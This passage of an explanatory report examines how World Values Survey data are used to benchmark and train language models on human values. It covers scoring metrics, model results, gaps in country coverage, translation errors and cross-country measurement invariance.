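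| Model A | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The people's cumulative shares, counted from the left, are 40, 60 and 80 percent at the first three options. Model A's are 20, 60 and 80 percent, which differ from the people's by 20 points at one option, so its distance is 0.2 divided by 3, or 0.07. Model B's are 20, 40 and 60 percent, which differ by 20 points at all three options, so its distance is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.20. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.22 for both models.

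The calculation assumes that all steps on a scale are equal, which Zhao and colleagues call arguable. The same distance also means different things on different questions. A distance of 0.2 is an error of 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but an average shift of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale.

### The probe set and the 2024 results

Running a model on all 3.2 million test examples would be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues drew a small probe set. They took the first three questions from each of the survey's 12 topics, 36 in all. They divided people into 48 groups by continent (six), urban or rural residence (two) and level of education (four). Two groups, both of rural people in Oceania with little schooling, had too few members. For every question, they drew five people at random from each of the other 46 groups, giving 36 × 46 × 5 = 8,280 examples.

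The prompt gave the person's country, type of settlement and education, and asked how "Person X" would answer and why. The main results pool all the groups, comparing 230 human answers to a question with 230 answers from the model. Zhao and colleagues also calculated two baselines. The uniform baseline spreads its answers evenly over the scale. The majority baseline gives every member of a group that group's most common real answer. The table shows results for four models of the time, with the baselines' shares counted from the paper's distances for each question.

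| Method | Average distance | Questions with a distance below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.14 | 75.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.16 | 72.2% |
| Uniform baseline | 0.17 | 63.9% |
| Majority baseline | 0.26 | 25.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.38 | 11.1% |

GPT-3.5's 75 percent looks much less impressive next to the uniform baseline's 64 percent. GPT-3.5 was closer to the human answers than the uniform baseline on 18 of the 36 questions, tied on two and was further away on 16. It did very well where people largely agree. On the first question in the survey, about the importance of family, its distance from the human answers was 0.02, against 0.48 for the uniform baseline. But when asked whether incomes should be more equal, people gave answers all along the scale, and GPT-3.5's distance was 0.23, against 0.09 for the uniform baseline.

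The majority baseline did badly for the opposite reason. It predicts the most common answer for everyone in a group, which removes all disagreement within the group, and it scored worse than a method that uses no information about the answers. So a model can do well on this test by producing a realistic spread of answers, even if it is poor at predicting who gives which answer.

This also makes it hard to say how much the demographic information helped. Without it, GPT-3.5's average distance was 0.29, twice its distance with the information, and Mixtral's was 0.24. Vicuna and Alpaca did slightly better without it. The prompts with demographic information described many different people, while the prompts without it repeated one request 230 times and left the model to make up a person. Some of GPT-3.5's improvement with demographic information may therefore come from the greater variety of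 those prompts.

### Results for newer models

Later papers use the benchmark in different ways, so their figures cannot be combined into a ranking. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave the probe questions to gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and had them answer as invented personas. Only 52 to 59 percent of the comparisons had a distance below 0.2.

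That is worse than GPT-3.5's result in 2024, but it is probably weak evidence about progress, because Greco and colleagues compare each demographic group separately and the probe set has just five human answers per group and question. Suppose a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts exactly that. Three times in eight, a sample of five people will split 4–1 or 5–0, and the model's correct prediction will be off by 0.3 or 0.5. It would therefore pass the 0.2 threshold only 62.5 percent of the time. The error is smaller on longer scales, but even on a ten-point question with evenly spread answers, sampling error alone averages about 0.15.

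In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the benchmark instead of only prompting them. Their method adds eight adapters (small sets of extra weights) to a model whose own weights stay fixed. A router activates two adapters based on the question and the person's demographic profile, so groups with conflicting values need not share the same weights. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, where accuracy is the percentage of answers the model predicted exactly.

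| Method | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| No training or persona | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Demographic persona | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Three examples from similar people | 28.1% | 0.230 |
| Training all the model's weights | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |

Showing the model three examples lowered its accuracy but brought its answers much closer to the human distribution, so one measure can improve while the other worsens. CuMA scored best on both. On demographic profiles that Sun and colleagues had kept out of training, it still reached 48.1 percent accuracy and 0.210 on the distribution measure. Its macro-F1 score, which weights every answer option equally, was much lower at 31.5, suggesting that it often misses the rarer answers. Sun and colleagues split the data themselves, using ten parts for training and one for testing, so these figures are not comparable with results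 on the original test set.

An average over questions can also hide serious failures. In *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) tested four language models on WorldValuesBench data and gave examples where several did worse than random answers. They propose reporting a curve instead of a single average. For each question, they estimate the largest gap between the model's answers and people's answers that is consistent with sampling error. They rank the questions by this gap, so a developer can see, for instance, the gap that nine in ten questions stay below.

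### What a good score shows

A model can match the distribution of a group's answers exactly and still be wrong about every person in it. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2, 3, 1, 4 and 1 for them in that order, every prediction is wrong, but the Wasserstein distance is zero because the two distributions are identical.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for this problem in real models. They used 16 of the probe questions and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models each person's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. For comparison, they built a lookup table from half of the survey's respondents. For a person from the other half, the table returns the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age group. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it returns the most common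 answer among people of the same country.

The lookup table was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the models were right between 17.0 and 24.9 percent of the time when giving a single answer. When the models instead gave a probability for each option, the best result was 27.7 percent, from Sonnet 4.6. The table's answers were also closer on average, off by 1.74 scale points, compared with at least 1.83 for the models' single answers. However, when Chen and colleagues pooled the probabilities, the overall distributions were fairly close to the human ones for the two models that reliably produced usable output. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.037 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.046 for the larger Llama. When asked for probabilities, Haiku 4.5 gave invalid replies 40 percent of the time, and the smaller Llama did so 85 percent of the time.

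The comparison favours the lookup table in one respect, because the table contains real answers from the same survey, while the models had only what they learned in training. It is still a fair test for anyone with access to the survey, who could use the table instead of a model. No such table exists for a country or question that no survey covers. The table was also wrong about six people in ten, so there is little reason to expect a model to predict individuals well from a few demographic facts.

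Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a person's group determines the answer:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

A value of 0 means that group membership gives no information about the answer, and 1 means that it predicts the answer perfectly. On most questions, the value was higher for the models than for real people. With single answers, some of this excess is hard to avoid, because a method that makes its best guess for each profile removes the disagreement within groups, as the lookup table does. But Sonnet 4.6's typical excess was about 0.10 whether it gave single answers or probabilities, so this cannot be the whole explanation. On whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated people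 differed by 74.

A good score on the probe set does not show that a model can estimate the opinions of any real population either. Zhao and colleagues drew equally from each group to make the set diverse. As a result, 30 of the 230 answers to each question come from Oceania and only 40 from Asia, although Asia has more than half of the world's people and Oceania less than 1 percent. An estimate of a population's opinion would have to weight each group by its size.

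Wu and Bodhwani point out that when groups are weighted equally, splitting one group into two can increase its influence even though no one's answers have changed. The choice of weights may have little effect on a model's score. When Chen and colleagues reweighted their uneven sample to match the full set of survey respondents, Sonnet 4.6's divergence only moved from 0.0371 to 0.0373. The choice of weights can have a much larger effect on the estimate of public opinion. If 80 percent agree in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 20 percent agree in the rest, 26 percent of the population agrees, but weighting the two groups equally gives 50 percent.

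## Countries, groups and years the surveys miss

Some countries have no survey. In others, the survey skipped certain questions or certain people, and most of the answers are now several years old. Weights can correct for a group that makes up too little of a sample, but they can't replace answers from people who were never interviewed.

### Countries without a survey

The figures usually given for the surveys' reach exceed 90 percent of the world's population. *European Values Study and World Values Survey* (ESRA, 2025), a session description from a conference of survey researchers, gives 92 percent, in over 120 countries and societies. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022) gives 94.5 percent for the WVS. Both figures count every country that has taken part since 1981, including those that dropped out decades ago.

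The share of the world's population covered is lower for the 2017–2022 round. Based on approximate 2024 populations, the countries that GESIS lists make up about 84 percent of the world for the joint EVS/WVS dataset and 80 percent for WVS wave 7 alone. India accounts for about 18 percentage points of each figure. Release 5.0 of wave 7, the basis of WorldValuesBench, lacks India and Uzbekistan and so covers only about 62 percent.

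The table lists all 92 countries and territories. The percentages are the approximate share of each region's people who live in a listed country.

| Region | Countries and territories | Share of people | Largest absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa (4) | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe | 34% | DR Congo, Tanzania, South Africa, Sudan, Uganda |
| Middle East and North Africa (9) | Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia, Turkey | 69% | Algeria, Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
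| South and Central Asia (8) | Bangladesh, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 95% | Afghanistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka |
| East and South-East Asia (14) | China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, Mongolia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | 98% | North Korea, Cambodia |
| Latin America and Caribbean (13) | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Peru, Puerto Rico, Uruguay, Venezuela | 89% | Haiti, Dominican Republic, Cuba |
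| North America and Oceania (4) | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United States | 97% | Papua New Guinea |
| Europe and Caucasus, in WVS wave 7 (14) | Andorra, Armenia, Cyprus, Czechia, Germany, Great Britain, Greece, Netherlands, Northern Ireland, Romania, Russia, Serbia, Slovakia, Ukraine | 54% | France, Italy, Spain, Poland (all in the EVS) |
| Europe and Caucasus, EVS only (26) | Albania, Austria, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Georgia, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | 43% | Belgium, Ireland (in neither survey) |

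The largest gap is in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 850 million people live in countries without a survey, roughly two-thirds of everyone the joint dataset misses. The region has nearly 16 percent of the world's population but only 4 of the 92 countries and territories in the dataset, while Europe and the Caucasus have about 9 percent of the population and 40 of the 92. An average that counts every country equally therefore gives Europe and the Caucasus ten times the weight of sub-Saharan Africa.

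Coverage has not grown steadily. Ghana, Rwanda and South Africa are in the IHSN catalogue's list for wave 6 of the WVS, but none took part in wave 7. The organisers had hoped to expand from 60 countries to 80, according to the Institute for Futures Studies, but reached 66. The EVS shrank from 47 countries and regions in 2008 to 37 in its 2017 wave, according to European Values Study's *About EVS* (GESIS counts 36).

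Funding explains much of the gap in country coverage. National teams raise their own money, so whether a country is surveyed depends partly on whether someone there, or someone abroad interested in it, wins a grant.

Pew's surveys cover fewer people but fill a few of the gaps. Its spring 2025 survey covered 25 countries that together have less than half of the world's population. They included Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, but not China, Pakistan, Bangladesh or Ethiopia. Combining several years of Pew data adds countries, but, as in GlobalOpinionQA, respondents in different countries will not all have been asked the same questions.

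### Questions that some countries were not asked

A country can be in the survey data and still have no answers to a particular question. For example, the WVS did not ask people in Egypt in 2018 how much confidence they had in the police, according to a study of survey quality in Arab countries (Glas and Kostenko 2024, *We have come a long way and we have a long way*). Egypt is missing from Tao and colleagues' version of the Inglehart–Welzel map because of a similar gap.

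These gaps are easy to overlook when a program processes the whole file at once. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models on 16 WVS questions, including one about confidence in the police, and ten countries, including Egypt. Their training data therefore cannot contain any real Egyptian answers to the police question. This probably has little effect on their overall results. It would matter more in a value profile of an Egyptian if a developer filled the gap with a regional average or a language model's guess, because readers of the finished profile couldn't tell that value from a real answer.

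Sometimes interviewers ask a question but few people answer it. On average, about 3 percent of answers were missing in the surveys that Glas and Kostenko studied, but the share was far higher for questions about gender equality in the 2011 WVS in Morocco. The people who answered may have held different views from those who declined.

### People missing within a country

Because both surveys cover only private households, they exclude prisoners, soldiers in barracks, residents of care homes and people without a home.

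Language excludes many more people. According to Gedeshi and colleagues, WVS teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks, while the EVS threshold is 5 percent. In India, the WVS interviewed people only in Hindi. That may well have followed the rule, since no other Indian language is the mother tongue of 10 percent of the population. But 5 percent of Indians is over 70 million people. The EVS threshold would have added Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil.

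In Pakistan, interviewers used only Urdu, although most Pakistanis grow up speaking Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi or another language. Many learn Urdu at school, so the survey probably missed people with little education most often. By contrast, the Philippine survey used seven languages, and the Nigerian one used Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

Some samples also leave out whole regions. Glas and Kostenko report that in 2013 the WVS interviewed no one in 18 of Tunisia's 24 provinces or in 10 of Iraq's 19. By 2018 only two Iraqi provinces were missing. Pew's early surveys of Egypt sampled only Cairo and treated the results as national. A model trained on such data cannot learn how rural Egyptians differ from people in the capital.

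People who refuse to take part are harder to account for, because the file has no record of their opinions. Suppose 60 percent of the people approached agree to an interview, and 40 percent of them say that most people can be trusted. If only 20 percent of those who refused would have said so, the true figure is 32 percent, not the 40 percent found in the survey. Weighting by age and sex would not fix this unless the refusers differed in age or sex. Questions about trust are likely to have this kind of error, since people who are wary of strangers are probably less willing to let an interviewer in.

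### Two surveys of the same Arab countries

Values surveys are hard to check because no census records attitudes such as trust in the police. Glas and Kostenko instead compared the WVS with the Arab Barometer, a regional survey with similar questions. If two surveys of the same population disagree substantially, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because they could be wrong in the same way.

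The paper's title refers to 16 Arab countries, but its 16 pairs of surveys come from only 11. Eleven pairs date from 2011–2014. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia each have a second pair from 2018–2019, and only these five pairs use WVS wave 7. In most pairs, the two surveys took place within about a year of each other.

The study compares four attitudes: trust in people generally, trust in the police, and whether men should have priority in university education or make better political leaders. Glas and Kostenko measured the gap between two answer distributions with Duncan's dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares for each option:

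$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The index is the share of people in one survey who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. If 40 percent of people in one survey and 50 percent in the other say most people can be trusted, the index is 0.10.

The index averaged 0.09 for general trust and 0.16 to 0.17 for the other three attitudes. It was above 0.20 across the attitudes in Algeria (2013–2014), Kuwait (2014) and Lebanon (2013), and below 0.10 in Iraq (2013) and Lebanon (2018). Arab Barometer respondents tended to be more trusting and more supportive of gender equality than WVS respondents, so a profile based on the WVS alone would usually describe a more conservative person.

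Glas and Kostenko then tested whether the two surveys agree about which people hold which attitudes. They related each attitude to sex, age, education, marital status and employment. About 65 percent of these relationships did not differ significantly between the surveys. In 17 percent, the difference was large enough to change a researcher's conclusion, for instance because education mattered in one survey and not in the other. The share with such large differences reached 30 percent for Algeria in 2013–2014, Tunisia in 2013 and Iraq in 2018, but was 5 percent for Libya, Morocco and Kuwait. A model has to learn these relationships to predict answers from a demographic persona.

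The obvious explanations did not account for the gaps:

- **Different samples.** Glas and Kostenko weighted each pair so that the two samples had the same mix of demographic groups. The index changed by less than 0.01 in 44 of 63 comparisons, and the number of conflicting conclusions rose in nine of the 16 pairs.
- **Invented interviews.** They searched for respondents whose answers matched someone else's on at least 85 percent of the questions, a sign that an interviewer may have made them up. Such cases made up 19.5 percent of the Algerian WVS sample and 16 percent of the Moroccan one, but under 5 percent in 25 of the 32 surveys. Removing them rarely changed the results.
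- **Fear of answering honestly.** The surveys did not disagree consistently more in less democratic countries. They did disagree more about gender equality than about general trust, which would fit people giving socially acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, but this evidence is indirect.

Glas and Kostenko conclude that Arab surveys vary too much in quality to be judged as a whole, and they advise researchers to use both sources where possible. The differences between the surveys limit how precisely anyone can score a model. On the three more contentious attitudes, a model whose answers are 0.16 away from the WVS is no further from it than the Arab Barometer typically is. A low score for an Arab country can therefore reflect errors in the survey as well as in the model, and small differences between models there mean very little.

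### The age of the answers and the next wave

Wave 7 interviews began in Bolivia in January 2017 and ended in India in July 2023. The American answers come from April and May 2017, so no American now under 27 was old enough to take part. The Ukrainian interviews took place in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion, and those in Myanmar ended a year before the 2021 coup. Answers about security or confidence in the army have very likely changed since then, though answers about God may have changed little.

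Differences in survey dates also complicate comparisons. People in some countries were interviewed before the pandemic and others after it began, so differences between countries may partly reflect the year of the interviews. Czechia appears in the joint dataset twice, with EVS interviews from 2017 and WVS interviews from 2022, and a developer who pools the two samples gets an average that describes neither year.

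New data are coming slowly. In a call for researchers to lead national surveys, the World Values Survey (2025) reported that wave 8 had started in Canada and Thailand and was under way or about to begin in 17 other countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. Teams in Chile, Germany, Mexico and elsewhere were still looking for funding. The organisers aim to cover more than 80 countries and asked specifically for researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, Central America, South-East Asia and the Middle East to lead surveys there.

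South Africa has already returned to the survey, with interviewers questioning 4,000 people in seven languages between October and December 2024, according to Alexander's final report. Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8* describes completed fieldwork in Indonesia. But Alexander expects Wave 8 to finish by the end of 2028, about two years late.

As of May 2026, the World Values Survey news page listed no public release of wave 8 data. National teams get early access to the data, including other countries' data, so academic papers may use them before AI developers can download them. Wave 7 took about three years from its first interviews to the 2020 release that Gedeshi and colleagues describe. At the same pace, a first, partial release of wave 8 would come in 2027.

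The next European round, which the European Values Study (2023) agreed to run with the WVS, is at an earlier stage. King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026), published in July, reports that researchers in Britain only recently secured funding. The questionnaire keeps the long-running questions and adds subjects from European Union policy, such as the rule of law and a sustainable future. A developer who wants the broadest coverage still has to use answers from 2017–2023.

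### Ways of filling in a missing country

The simplest option is to leave the country out, which avoids inventing opinions for people in, say, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. PLURAL, the training dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, currently covers 20 countries, and its method could extend to at most the 92 in the joint dataset. But leaving a country out is not neutral, because people there can still use the model. Without local data, it will express its default values, which Durmus and colleagues found to be closest to those of Americans and some other Western publics.

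A shortage of local participants can also hinder the evaluation of models. Agarwal and colleagues wanted local people in five countries to judge their models' replies, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and in Zimbabwe, the only African country of the five.

Another option is to borrow answers from a neighbouring country or a wider cultural zone. This assumes that countries in a zone resemble one another on the questions that matter. Long before language models, Inglehart and Welzel addressed the general problem in a paper on predicting the responses of publics not yet surveyed, published in the World Values Survey's *Paper Series*. A developer can test the assumption with existing data by hiding Kenya's answers, predicting them from those of Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and comparing the predictions with the real ones. Even a good result would not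 show that the method works for the whole region, because none of the four countries is French-speaking, which leaves Senegal, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo without a close counterpart in the data.

A developer can also rely on what the model learned from its training text, usually by naming the country in the prompt. This works only if that text contains enough reliable information about the country's people. Results from surveyed countries are discouraging. Liu and colleagues' models did worst on countries such as Libya and Myanmar, and Durmus and colleagues' country prompts sometimes moved answers in the wrong direction. Unsurveyed countries may well have even less text about them, and nobody can measure the model's error there without survey answers to compare against.

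For DVMap, Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict answers from 11 demographic attributes, including the country's name, hoping that the links between, say, religion and values would hold in new countries. They trained the models on data from Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, then tested them on 7,973 examples from eight other countries: Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Vietnam.

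On average, training raised the share of exactly correct answers for all four Qwen3 models. The gain was 16.2 points for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 10.7 for the 1.7-billion version, 2.8 for the 4-billion version and 5.3 for the 8-billion version. The two smallest models, which presumably started with the least information about these countries, improved most.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family. Its results for new countries can be compared with its results for new demographic groups in the ten training countries.

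| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wasserstein distance before | Wasserstein distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, same countries | 36.2% | 49.0% | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| New countries | 36.9% | 48.4% | 0.197 | 0.183 |

The model's accuracy at predicting a person's answer improved almost as much in the new countries as in the old ones, but its predictions of how answers are distributed within a country improved only about a third as much. It still predicted the wrong answer for people in the new countries more than half the time.

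Zhu and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that values depend largely on personal circumstances that work similarly across cultures, and much less on the country. The prompt still names the country, so the model can draw on information it already had about Nigeria or Vietnam. Training may also have taught it which answers are common almost everywhere, such as that family is very important. Comparing the model with a method that always gives the most common answer from the ten training countries would show how much of the gain comes from learning these common answers.

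All eight countries are also in wave 7, which was necessary to score the predictions, and only one of them, Nigeria, is in sub-Saharan Africa. The result is reasonable evidence that training on some surveyed countries helps with others, but weaker evidence that it helps with countries no survey covers, which are on average poorer and more often at war.

The remaining option is to add real answers from a regional survey. Afrobarometer covered 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 and 2027 it hopes to cover 40, home to almost 80 percent of the continent's population. WVS wave 7 covers eight African countries, including those in North Africa. Afrobarometer's answers are also several years newer.

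Afrobarometer asks different questions from the WVS, so a Ghanaian profile based on it would not contain the same items as a Kenyan profile based on the WVS. Even when two surveys ask nearly identical questions, their results can differ by 9 to 17 points, as in the Arab comparison. A researcher could estimate the typical difference from countries in both surveys, such as Kenya and Nigeria, and adjust for it. In the Arab data, however, the difference varied so much between countries that one correction for a whole region would be rough. Even so, this is the only one of these methods that starts from what people in the missing country told an interviewer.

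## Translation and the comparability of answers across countries

Answers from two countries are comparable only if people in both were asked the same question. Most respondents hear the questions in a language other than English, and Liu and colleagues counted more than 50 translations for wave 7 of the WVS. AI researchers usually print the answers next to the English wording, so if a translator changed the meaning of a question, someone working from the English file won't notice.

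### How the surveys translate their questions

The World Values Survey gives its national teams a master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Each team translates it into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of the population, and the central office checks each translation before interviews can start. Questions repeated from an earlier wave keep their existing translation, so that changes in wording do not cause changes in the answers over time.

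It is not always clear which translations interviewers used. For India, the data documentation gives Hindi as the only interview language, while Liu and colleagues list questionnaires in Bengali, English, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu. A developer can check the data files, which record the language of each interview.

The European Values Study (EVS) uses a team method called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation. According to the EVS's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, at least two people translate each new question independently, then agree on a version with a reviewer. An adjudicator compares that version with the master questionnaire, and many countries test the translation in a small study. Repeated questions skip the translation step. Countries that share a language, such as French, German or Russian, also coordinate their wordings,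 according to the EVS's *Methodology EVS 2017*.

For Pew Research Center's international surveys, a local polling firm translates the questions and a separate firm comments on the translation line by line. The two firms usually need at least two rounds to agree, and Pew's staff settle any remaining disagreements. *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022) gives an example from a survey of India in 17 languages. The English question was "Do your children ever read scripture?", and the second firm noticed that the first Hindi version referred specifically to Hindu scriptures, although interviewers were going to ask Muslims and Christians too.

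Back translation, an older method of checking translations, can miss clumsy or overly literal wording. A second translator puts the translated text back into English, and researchers compare the result with the original. The second translator may smooth over the flaws and produce good English, so the comparison doesn't reveal them.

Pew Research Center also reuses its old translations, as its *Questionnaire Design and Translation* explains, so an old mistake can survive for decades. The European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme allow changes mainly when a translation is clearly wrong or the language has changed, according to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan. Such a change improves the new data but makes it hard to compare with the old.

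### When respondents hear a different question

In 2001, 99 percent of Vietnamese respondents to the WVS appeared to favour military rule. Five years later, only a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman traced this and similar swings to the translations in *World values lost in translation* (2014), an article on the political science site Good Authority. The English item was "Having the army rule". The table shows the wording used in five countries, translated back into English, and roughly how many respondents approved.

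| Country | Earlier wording | In favour | Later wording | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | "the role of the military" (2001) | 99% | not known (2006) | 33% |
| Iran | "strong government" (2000) | 83% | "military government" (2007) | 33% |
| Albania | "having military rules" (1998) | 83% | "having a military regime" (2002) | 13% |
| Indonesia | "having clear rules concerning the armed forces" (2001) | 96% | the same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
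| Jordan | "army rule" (2001) | 59% | unchanged (2007) | 74% |

Kurzman had both wordings for Iran and Albania, but he could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire, so his explanation for Vietnam is partly a guess. In Jordan, support rose by 15 points even though the wording was accurate and did not change, so translation does not explain every jump. Indonesia's figures look the most stable of the five countries, but its respondents were not asked the intended question in either survey.

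In Peru, the share of people who chose unselfishness as an important quality for children rose from 16 to 50 percent in five years, after the Spanish wording changed from "thinking of others, altruism" to "solidarity". The autonomy index on the Inglehart–Welzel map comes from the same list of children's qualities.

Translation errors can also affect findings about the whole world. Inglehart and Welzel noted that a weak correlation involving pro-democracy values existed only because of Vietnam. They suggested that the army's role in national liberation might explain the Vietnamese answers, but the wording of the question was probably the cause.

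Sometimes the master questionnaire itself creates the problem. The wave 5 version asked how often people attend religious services, but a note told teams in "Islamic societies" to ask how often the respondent prays instead. Both answers went into one variable. In *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, the sociologist Maksim Rudnev found that only the teams in Morocco and Malaysia clearly asked about prayer. Those in Turkey, Indonesia, Mali and Burkina Faso asked about attendance, although the questionnaires in the last two countries included a French translation of the note. Jordan's team asked separate questions about daily prayers and about Friday prayers at the mosque. Rudnev doesn't speak most of these languages and relied on machine translation, so some details may be wrong.

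Malaysia's answer codes are also out of order. The first seven run from "more than once a week" to "never", and the team then added four more, including code 9 for "five times on most days". Anyone who treated the original codes as a scale would rank a Malaysian who prays five times a day as less religious than one who never prays.

A value profile can easily pass on this kind of mistake. The sentence "You attend religious services once a week" would be wrong about a Moroccan who told the interviewer she prays once a week.

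If translation makes answers less comparable, countries that share a language should give more comparable answers. Researchers tested this with a 21-item values questionnaire from two rounds of the European Social Survey and found that the items worked more alike in countries that used the same language than in countries that used different ones. Translation is probably part of the reason, but countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, also tend to share much of their history and culture.

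### Measurement invariance

Even a perfect translation may not make answers comparable. People in one country may avoid the ends of a scale, or a question about divorce may bring to mind legal arguments in one country and religious ones in another. Measurement invariance is the condition that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every country compared.

The usual test treats each answer as the result of a value that nobody can observe directly:

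$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{value} + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misheard word.

Suppose a question about divorce measures how much people value personal freedom, and three invented countries have the following intercepts and loadings. The last two columns show the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 10, among people whose score for valuing personal freedom is 5 and among those whose score is 8.

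| Country | Intercept | Loading | Answer at value 5 | Answer at value 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

People in countries A and B who value freedom equally differ by 1.5 points in their answers, perhaps because the translator in B chose a harsher word for "divorce". A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that B is more conservative. Differences among people in A can still be compared with differences among people in B, because a three-unit rise in how much someone values freedom adds 1.8 points to their answer in both countries. In country C, the same rise adds only 0.9 points, so the question also makes people there look more alike than they are.

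Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, sets out the three levels that researchers test:

1. Configural invariance requires that the same questions relate strongly to the value in every country. A question about "the role of the military" would probably fail as a measure of support for military rule.
2. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A and B pass, and C fails. At this level researchers can compare how a value relates to, say, age or income in different countries.
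3. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Only then can they compare national averages.

To run the test, a researcher fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then forces the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well. If the model fits much worse after a step, that level of invariance fails. The cutoff for "much worse" is partly a convention. One common rule is to reject metric invariance when a fit index that runs from 0 to 1 falls by more than 0.01 and other measures of fit also worsen. That rule comes from simulations with two groups, and later researchers proposed a cutoff of 0.02 for surveys with many countries.

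Scalar invariance often fails when there are many countries. Researchers can then drop the worst questions or countries, or settle for partial invariance, in which at least half the questions work the same way everywhere. Newer methods estimate national averages while allowing small differences between countries. Sokolov used one of these methods on wave 6 questions about whether people understand democracy in terms of free elections and civil rights. Across 60 countries, the standard test did not support accurate comparisons, but the newer method gave reasonably precise national averages.

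All of these methods need several questions about the same value, because with only one question researchers cannot separate the intercept from the value. An average of 3.5 in country B could come from a value of 5 with B's own intercept of 0.5, or from a value of 2.5 with A's intercept of 2.0.

### The dispute over value scales

Some of the sharpest arguments about measurement invariance concern self-expression values, which form one axis of the map. In 2015, the political scientists Alemán and Woods tested the self-expression index and questioned whether it was comparable across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, wrote that they were among the few who had tried to test it. He and a colleague had attempted much the same test, but the differences between countries were so large that their models never reached a solution.

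Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that the test was the wrong standard. They rejected its assumptions that a good measure is one whose questions correlate with each other, and that patterns among individuals matter more than patterns among countries. Their example was emancipative values, Welzel's measure of support for personal freedom and equal opportunities, which overlaps with the self-expression axis. They argued that the questions in such a measure may not correlate at all among individuals, while the measure still correlates strongly with other characteristics of countries. In their view, a measure's validity depends on these outside correlations.

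*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) tested Welzel's index and found that its scale was not invariant across countries or across the cultural zones into which Welzel groups them. A simulation in the paper's supplement shows how measurement bias in whole countries can strengthen the correlations between national averages.

Different answering habits can create a correlation between countries whose views are identical, which is a problem for Welzel and Inglehart. In an invented example, four countries hold exactly the same views on two subjects, with a true average of 5 on both. Answering habits lower every answer by 0 points in the first country, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and 3 in the fourth. The recorded averages are then 5, 4, 3 and 2 on both subjects, so the two correlate perfectly across countries. A strong country-level correlation therefore can't rule out bias, at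 least when the other variable also comes from a survey. A correlation with something measured independently, such as whether a country holds free elections, is better evidence against bias.

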